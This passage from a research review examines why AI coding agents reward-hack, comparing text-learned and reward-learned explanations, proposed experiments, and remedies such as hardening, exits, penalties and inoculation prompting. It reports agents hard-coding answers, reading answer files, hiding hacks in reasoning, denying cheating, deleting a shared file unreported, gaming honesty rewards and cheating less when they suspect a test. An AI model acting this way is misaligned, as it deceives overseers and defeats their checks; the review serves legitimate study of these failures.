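Neither kind of experiment can show whether text and reward work together. For that, researchers need four groups, with and without the added text and with and without rewarded shortcuts. Here are some invented figures for the share of episodes in which a model cheats:

| | Loopholes closed in training | Shortcuts rewarded in training |
|---|---|---|
| No added text about cheating | 2% | 20% |
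| Added text about cheating | 8% | 60% |

Text alone adds 6 percentage points to the 2% baseline, and reward alone adds 18. If the two effects simply added up, together they would give 2 + 6 + 18 = 26%. The table shows 60%, which looks like strong evidence that each strengthens the other's effect.

The picture changes if we use odds, the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating. At 2% the odds are 2/98, or about 0.020. Text alone multiplies them by 4.26 and reward alone by 12.25. Applying both gives

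0.0204 × 4.26 × 12.25 ≈ 1.07

which corresponds to about 52%. (Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds.) On this scale, 60% is only a little more than we'd expect from two separate effects.

The choice of scale can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the last group had cheated 40% of the time. That is more than the 26% we'd expect from adding the effects of text and reward in percentages, so the two would seem to reinforce each other. But it is less than the 52% we'd expect from adding them in log-odds, so on that scale they would seem to weaken each other.

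Log-odds are the better starting point here because, in the simple training rule from the earlier worked example, each step adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of cheating. With the rewards used there, 28 steps would take one model from 2% to about 20%, and another from 8% to about 52%. In this example, the text only raises the second model's starting rate, so a result near 52% would not be evidence that text changes how a model responds to reward.

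With 100 episodes per group, researchers could clearly distinguish 60% from 26%. Distinguishing 60% from 52% would take roughly 2,500 episodes per group, mainly because the group that cheats 2% of the time provides so few cases of cheating. That estimate doesn't account for differences between repeated training runs, which can be large.

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat only when it had both the reward and a few examples of cheating, which is an extreme version of this pattern. However, the examples were worked solutions by another model, so they taught Qwen how to cheat directly, unlike text about frustrated people.

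In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) varied both whether a model was trained on documents about reward hacking and whether it could later earn reward by cheating. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. They then trained this model, and a version without the documents, on 103 programming problems with wrong tests and usable loopholes. Other runs used the same problems with the loopholes closed. With the documents, nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than without them. By the end, though, the runs that had learned to cheat did so about 100% of the time in both groups. Comparing only those final rates, on any scale, would miss the documents' effect because neither group had room to go higher. The time a model takes to reach, say, 50% would be a better measure.

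Jose and Stastny point out that their documents both explained the hacks and approved of them, and either could have sped up the cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggest that the explanation matters. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained four models on about 70,000 documents describing three exploits. The models learned about the exploits but, before reinforcement learning, almost never used them unless the prompt encouraged it. After reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt, both Olmo models cheated and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the training prompt also described the exploits, all four learned to cheat. If documents increase cheating by telling a model where the loophole is, that effect supports the optimization account as much as the script account. Every set of runs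 described the exploits in documents, in the prompt or in both, so the study can't show what effect reward would have had without those descriptions.

Hu and colleagues also ran a small crossed experiment. After training that left all their models reasoning little about reward, they rewarded both intended solutions and cheats that were technically correct. Cheating rose in every model, regardless of which documents it had been trained on. But the models trained on documents about a Claude that always hacks now reasoned about reward far more often than the others. The effect of text can therefore seem to disappear and then return once reward training begins, and a test given before that stage would miss it.

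### Following a model through training

Steering a model toward a frustration-like state at successive checkpoints could show when that state begins to affect cheating. If the link comes from text, steering should increase cheating even in a model that has only been pretrained. If it comes from reward, the effect should appear during reinforcement learning, and only in runs where exploiting loopholes was rewarded. Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo at several training stages, but their models chose between meaningless places and had no chance to cheat.

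The Olmo 3 models would suit this experiment because their developers publish the training data and checkpoints from every stage. Researchers could use honest examples to teach a pretrained checkpoint to use tools, then reward it for results in two separate runs, one with loopholes and one without. They could give every checkpoint the same impossible tasks, reporting failures either neutrally or in increasingly desperate terms. The first measurement, taken before any reward for results, would test the script account's central claim.

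A low rate at that point would be hard to interpret, because a model that can barely work as an agent may be unable to cheat. The internal direction might also shift during training, so a direction built at an early checkpoint might not match the same state later. Wu and Tang checked for this with a "shortcut" direction, built from paired sentences about people or systems that did or didn't game a measure. They rebuilt it after reinforcement learning, and it had hardly moved (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99). *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* also found that a direction derived from a trained model worked in the untrained one. Neither result guarantees that a frustration direction would be as stable, but researchers can run the same check on it.

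Testing the optimization account also requires measuring reward-seeking over the course of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a model follows what it believes a grader rewards. The researchers took several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and made two copies of each. They gave one copy documents claiming that the grader preferred one way of writing Python loops while some other authority, such as the user, preferred another. They gave the second copy documents claiming the reverse. If the first copy used the style it believed the grader preferred 80% of the time, and the second copy used that same style 30% of the time, the "grader gap" would be 50 points.

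The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the equivalent gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The researchers also tested honesty, using tasks that a model could finish only by breaking a promise. On these tasks, the model's beliefs about the grader had little effect at an early checkpoint but a large effect at a late one. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of GPT-OSS 120B that others had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

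This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more responsive to reward, and the documents contained nothing emotional. It doesn't show that loopholes caused the change, because there was no parallel run without them. The method would also miss cheating that has become a habit. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model can learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about a grader. The optimization account covers cheating with or without such thoughts, so a small gap wouldn't count against it.

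### Does the state carry the effect of failure?

Steering shows what a state can do when researchers impose it. To measure how much the frustration-like state contributes in an ordinary run, researchers could let the failures happen but hold the state at the level it has when nothing has gone wrong.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model cheats in 10% of episodes without failures and 40% after seven failures. When researchers repeat the seven failures but keep the state low, it cheats in 31%. The state then accounts for 9 of the 30 extra percentage points. The other 21 have some other cause, perhaps the model's inference that honest code won't pass. The state's share must be large for a strong script account to be right, and close to zero for a strict optimization account.

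Researchers would have to match the agent's state at each turn to its state in a run without failures, which would require much gentler pushes than Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used in Qwen. Even a gentle push could remove information along with the emotion. Their "going badly" direction mainly makes Qwen more likely to produce words about attempts and inability, such as "unable" and "can only", whereas the desperation direction makes words like "panic" more likely. Researchers would therefore need to check at every turn that the agent still has the information that the tests have failed.

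Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a direction that tracks expected success, such as the value axis that Jiang and colleagues found. If holding that direction steady removed the effect of failure and holding desperation steady didn't, the emotional part of the model's state would contribute little to the effect. If holding any one direction steady removed only a small share of the effect, the result would be inconclusive, because the model may represent the same thing in several places. Even if it removed a large share, researchers would need to measure the link before and after reward training to tell whether text or reward created it.

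### Problems for every design

The distinction between text and reward is blurring because pretraining text now includes writing by AI models, some of which learned to cheat from rewards in training. A new model trained on that writing can then learn the same cheating from text. Khalifa and colleagues saw a small-scale version of this when o4-mini's cheats got through a filter that kept whatever passed the test. Pretraining only on text from before AI agents existed would avoid the problem, but the resulting model would have no information about recent software.

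A model may also suspect that it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues added different opening phrases to the prompts of models that had learned to reward hack. Phrases that mentioned an evaluation reduced misaligned behaviour more than phrases that told the model to act well, though the differences were small and they tried this on only two models. Suspicion could easily distort an experiment on tone. Seven increasingly desperate error messages look staged, so a model might cheat less because it suspects a test, which would hide any effect of the desperate tone.

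Agents' written reasoning can't settle the question either, so experimenters have to count what agents do. Golechha and colleagues saw models work towards an honest solution in their reasoning and then submit a hack. The models that Baines and colleagues trained on a charter sometimes quoted it word for word before choosing profit.

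## Which remedies follow from each explanation, and which work?

Developers have to deal with cheating before anyone has fully explained it. The two explanations imply different changes because in one, agents learn to cheat from human text, and in the other, from shortcuts rewarded in training.

If agents cheat because they learned human patterns from text, developers can intervene at several points. Training on text in which people handle failure calmly should weaken the link between failing and cutting corners. Error messages without alarming language should make an agent less likely to act increasingly desperate. An accepted way to report an impossible task would give agents an alternative to cheating, and a monitor for frustration-like states could warn someone before an agent cheats.

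If agents cheat because training rewarded shortcuts, developers have to reward cheating less than honest work. They can make cheating harder, for example by grading with tests the agent never sees and moving answer files out of its reach. They can also subtract reward whenever a program detects cheating.

The timing of a remedy also matters. Locking the test file during training keeps the model from learning that editing tests earns reward, while locking it after training only removes an opportunity to cheat.

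### Giving the agent another way out

Giving agents an accepted way to stop working on a task has produced some of the largest drops in cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option to ImpossibleBench, it worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a similar split between companies. In one of their tests, an agent had to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one file was empty. The prompt said the check would only confirm that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking script and invented a summary of an article it had never seen. When the prompt told agents to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate at which they invented answers without disclosing it fell below 3%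 for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7%.

The exit worked less well on programming puzzles with one wrong test, where the agent could end the run with a "bailout" command. Across all the impossible tasks, an exit greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the other models cheated about as much as they did without one, or slightly more. The kind of exit may matter, because an agent that skips one file still delivers the rest of the work, while one that bails out of a puzzle delivers nothing.

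Prohibiting an exploit directly takes just as little effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each test, such as hard-coding the expected answers. Every model cheated less often except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had rarely cheated anyway. In a sales test, where agents could reach a quota by logging invalid sales, the rate of cheating dropped almost to zero. But developers can only forbid an exploit by name if they have already thought of it.

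General warnings are less dependable. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that looked possible and came with a planted way to cheat. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. Prohibitions are also weak when training rewards the forbidden behavior. When Hu and colleagues at Meta forbade three tricks in the training prompt but kept rewarding them, the models still learned to cheat, though later and less often.

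### Calmer text, calmer feedback and monitoring

The evidence for the other script remedies is weaker. OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AIs found no clear effect on agentic tasks after reward training. Documents describing failure as normal made Gemma 3 misbehave less in response to rejection, but also made it worse at catching mistakes. Santana and Vico tested calmer feedback and found that reassuring messages lowered a small model's desperation reading, but that model hardly cheated to begin with.

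Some measurements support monitoring. When cheating and honest runs of Qwen3.6-27B were paired at random, the "going badly" state rose more in the cheating run in 77% of pairs. If the rises in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm based on them that catches 70% of cheating runs would also go off in about 30% of honest ones. If 50 runs in 1,000 involved cheating, the alarm would catch 35 of them and raise 285 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine would be right. False alarms might be rarer in ordinary work, because the honest runs in that comparison were all failing. But the alarm would be little use for GPT-OSS-20B, in which the state didn't build up before the model cheated.

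A developer might instead train a model to stop sounding frustrated, but this could hide the state without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already cheated more under artificially strengthened desperation while its reasoning stayed composed, and rewarding composure could make such cases more common. Suppressing the state itself has a different drawback, because under strong suppression Qwen stopped recognising that its tests had failed.

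Reassuring text can mislead even when nobody has trained a model to produce it. In a CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 was asked to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checker had rejected seven attempts, the model found a colleague's submission. It reasoned that it shouldn't look because using the work would misrepresent its capabilities. Its next command opened the file, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had resisted.

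### Closing the loopholes

The evidence for hardening is stronger. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman randomised intermediate results, verified each step, protected the grading process and restricted which files agents could read. The share of runs with an exploit, averaged over all models and tasks, fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

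Protecting the grading process cut exploits by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. All four measures together cut exploits by 87.7%, which suggests that the measures mostly blocked different shortcuts. In the log task, o3 had copied answers from the grader's index. The hardened version removed the folder containing the index, and o3 then solved the task honestly.

The steady success rate doesn't prove that agents did honest work whenever they would otherwise have cheated. Thaman's grader recomputed the answers, so many forged results would have counted as failures before the hardening too. Hardening a trained agent's workspace also doesn't change what the agent tends to do. Most of the models Gui tested kept looking for leaked repairs after he had removed them all.

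The optimization account therefore gives a stronger reason to harden the training tasks. Khursheed and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had models practice fixing bugs with protected tests. One of the two character-trained models cheated far less after that practice than after training that rewarded cheats, but the difference was much smaller for the other.

Hidden tests need new inputs as well as protected files. Hu and colleagues at Meta audited their models' work with a stricter program that called each solution directly and compared its output with the expected answer. This defeated all three known tricks, including the one that made failing tests report a pass. But the stricter program used the same test inputs, and most of the Qwen solutions that passed it had hard-coded answers. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening unless evaluators keep up with models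 that find subtler exploits.

### Penalties and concealment

Penalties can work when a program detects the cheating reliably, as in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles. They also make it easier to reward an agent for honestly giving up.

Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest report that a task can't be done earns c, and an ordinary failure earns nothing. A cheat goes undetected with probability q and loses L if caught, so on average it earns

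q − (1 − q)L

If 70% of cheats go undetected and there is no penalty, cheating earns 0.7 on average. A report would have to earn more than that to be the better choice, but then the model would also do better to give up on any task it had less than a 70% chance of solving. With a penalty of 2 for detected cheats, cheating earns only 0.1, so a reward of 0.2 for reporting is enough, and the model still has reason to attempt any task it has more than a 20% chance of solving.

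The same penalty makes concealment more valuable. If the model finds a cheat that goes undetected 95% of the time instead of 70%, switching to it gains 0.25 without a penalty and 0.75 with one. Hu and colleagues cite two studies of real models, by Baker and colleagues and Hadida and colleagues, in which penalising what models disclosed in their reasoning or answers could lead them to obscure it.

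Models can hide their cheating even without a penalty for it, though. The Meta researchers rewarded only passing the tests and using the right format, yet in about 30% of the hacks by their two Qwen models, the reasoning hid the trick or presented it as legitimate. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the figure was close to 100%. Asking the agent afterwards may not help either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

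Rewarding honesty directly has the same problem, because a model can game that reward too. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The agents had also started addressing reviewers who did not appear in their instructions.

Developers can also have work reviewed before it is released. In the Meta experiments, fewer hacks got through when either the coding agent itself or a separate agent reviewed the code, but the separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions. Vaid found that rejecting a cheat does little to stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it.

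### Inoculation prompting

With inoculation prompting, developers permit or even request the unwanted behaviour during training and leave that instruction out afterwards. Two groups published the method in 2025. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples with a known flaw, using prompts that asked for it. If the examples contained code that merely satisfied the visible tests, the prompt requested code that passed those tests and failed on other inputs. In four settings, this reduced the unwanted behaviour the models showed without the instruction, and they still learned most of what the researchers wanted to teach them.

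Tan and colleagues showed that the effect can be selective. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When tested without that prompt, the model still wrote in capitals, but in English. Apparently, the model didn't adopt Spanish as a general habit because the prompt had already accounted for it.

When MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation in reinforcement learning, it limited the wider misconduct that otherwise came with cheating, but their model still learned to cheat.

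Both accounts can explain this. On one version of the script account, an assistant that cheats against its instructions is acting like a dishonest character, and training that rewards the cheating also strengthens that character's other habits, but an assistant that cheats on request is doing what it was asked. The model learned this distinction from human text, where exploiting a game's bugs for a tester is different from cheating in an exam.

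The optimization account can explain the result without appealing to characters. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change in the model as a whole. In an extreme case under GRPO, a task doesn't change the weights at all if the instruction already makes every response cheat and pass. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better.

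A later test was less encouraging. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. The model could exploit the grader by defining its own testing function, because the grader accepted the solution if that function ran without an error. The researchers measured accuracy with proper tests, and counted a response as a hack if its solution was wrong but it included its own test that passed.

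| Training | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| Penalty for any change, programmer prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty for change in the default persona | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

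Ordinary training raised accuracy, but the model hacked in about half of its responses, even when the prompt forbade it. With inoculation, the hacking rate ranged from 23.3% to 45.1% across four prompts, and most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. The 23.3% rate had a standard deviation of 17.4 points between runs.

This doesn't contradict MacDiarmid's result, since Zhao and colleagues measured only hacking, not wider misconduct. The loss of accuracy makes sense if a model told to hack earns its reward that way and gets less practice at solving problems. Inoculation may also have worked poorly because Qwen rarely produced this hack before training, even when asked, so training still had to build the habit. The published rates don't show whether this is right, because those for the untrained model come only from prompts that didn't ask for hacking.

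### Preserving the default persona

The last row of the table is Zhao and colleagues' own method, persona-preserving regularization. They propose that a model's default persona, the assistant that appears without special instructions, also influences its behaviour in more specific roles. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behaviour in many roles, while training that changes only a role distant from it should affect only that role.

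They tested this idea by fine-tuning models on four behaviours under 15 different prompts. The further a prompt moved Qwen3-4B's activations from their default before training, the more the learned behaviour stayed tied to that prompt (a correlation of 0.72). A model trained under a "playful mentor" prompt reward-hacked 18.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. This difference disappeared when they first reduced the distance by teaching the model to answer under that prompt as it would by default.

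Their method trains the model under one prompt while discouraging changes in how it answers with no system prompt. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = task loss + 0.05 × KL(new answers, original answers)

where the task loss falls as reward rises, and KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The researchers compute the second term only for answers given without a system prompt.

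The KL term is most sensitive to answers that the original model almost never gave. If a hack's probability rises from 0.01% to 20%, it contributes 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.0001), or about 1.5. An ordinary answer that rises from 10% to 20% contributes only 0.20 × ln 2, or about 0.14. The KL term therefore leaves the model fairly free to get better at programming but penalizes a new hack much more heavily.

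A standard KL penalty applies the same comparison under the training prompt. It also eliminated hacking, but accuracy under all four prompts stayed within three points of the untrained model's, whereas the new method kept nearly all of the accuracy gain. The new method also prevented hacking under the training prompt, where its penalty didn't directly apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this penalty made hacks rarer everywhere, so reinforcement learning had fewer to reward.

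If they are right, a method designed around personas works by interrupting the process described by the optimization account, in which training reinforces shortcuts that earn reward. The method also depends on the model being honest to begin with. The original Qwen never used this hack, but if it had, the same penalty would have helped preserve that behavior.

The method worked less completely when the researchers taught cheating directly through examples. The penalty cut Qwen's average hacking rate under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but under the training prompt the rate was 74.2% with the penalty and 69.0% without it. The reinforcement learning result comes from one small model and one loophole, so it is unknown how well the method would work in a large commercial agent.

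### Cheating rates in late 2026

Some of the newest models cheat rarely in published tests, while others still cheat most of the time. CheatBench, from September 2026, covers ten categories of work. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from visual clues, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata doesn't count as cheating unless the agent opens the file. In nine categories, the score is the share of runs or tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. In the tenth, it is how far the agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

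*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, tests agents in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model family | CheatBench, September 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
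|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | 47% (GPT-6) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| OpenAI Sol | 72% (GPT-6) | 1.1% (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Opus | 11% (5.5) | 4.1% (5.5) |
| Claude Fable | 46% (5.1) | 4.1% (5.2) |
| Gemini Flash | 75% (3.8) | 62.8% (3.8) |
| Grok | 78% (4.7) | 50.9% (4.7) |

The three models that appear in both columns scored 7 to 27 points lower in Gray Swan's test, so that test seems to draw out less cheating. The drops between versions of Astra, Sol and Fable are much larger, at 42 to 71 points, so some of that improvement is probably real, though the two tests count different things. Faisal also reports that Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and the four open-weight models between 16.6% and 44.1%. The uncertainty is considerable, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

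Average cheating rates also hide large differences between tasks. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories, but when asked to prove an open conjecture independently or as an assessment, it tried to open a planted proof in 62% of runs. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of one office task and in 2% of board games. Cheating rates also depend on the harness, the program that runs the model. When Phan and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in a general-purpose harness instead of Meta's own, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

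A low score could also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings, which come from a few days' work, as very tentative. In CheatBench, agents cheated no less in runs where they voiced suspicion that their honesty was being tested, but those runs predate Fable 5.2.

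### Does success support the account behind a remedy?

A remedy's success supports the account it is based on only if that success was less likely under the other account. If the chance that an exit will reduce cheating is 90% under the script account and 80% under the optimization account, then observing a reduction multiplies the odds in favour of the script account by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence.

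Most of the successful remedies could work under either explanation. Letting an agent stop and report a problem can interrupt a human pattern of frustration leading to cheating, but it can also show a reward-trained agent that a report will count as an acceptable result. Removing an answer file stops an agent from reading it, whatever its motive. The drop from 6.5% to 0.8% that Thaman reports is therefore good evidence that hardening works, but it does very little to explain why the agents cheated.

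Training on tasks without loopholes is more informative. If agents cheated mainly because of human stories, closing the loopholes in training should leave much of that tendency. The large difference in one of Khursheed and colleagues' models therefore favours the optimization account, though the smaller difference in the other model weakens this evidence. Calmer training text could provide comparable evidence for the script account if it reduced cheating without changing the rewards or damaging the model's ability to notice mistakes. No published result has clearly shown this so far.

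Commercial models can't provide this evidence when their developers change several parts of training at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company had changed both the mix of pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning, so the improvement is consistent with either explanation.
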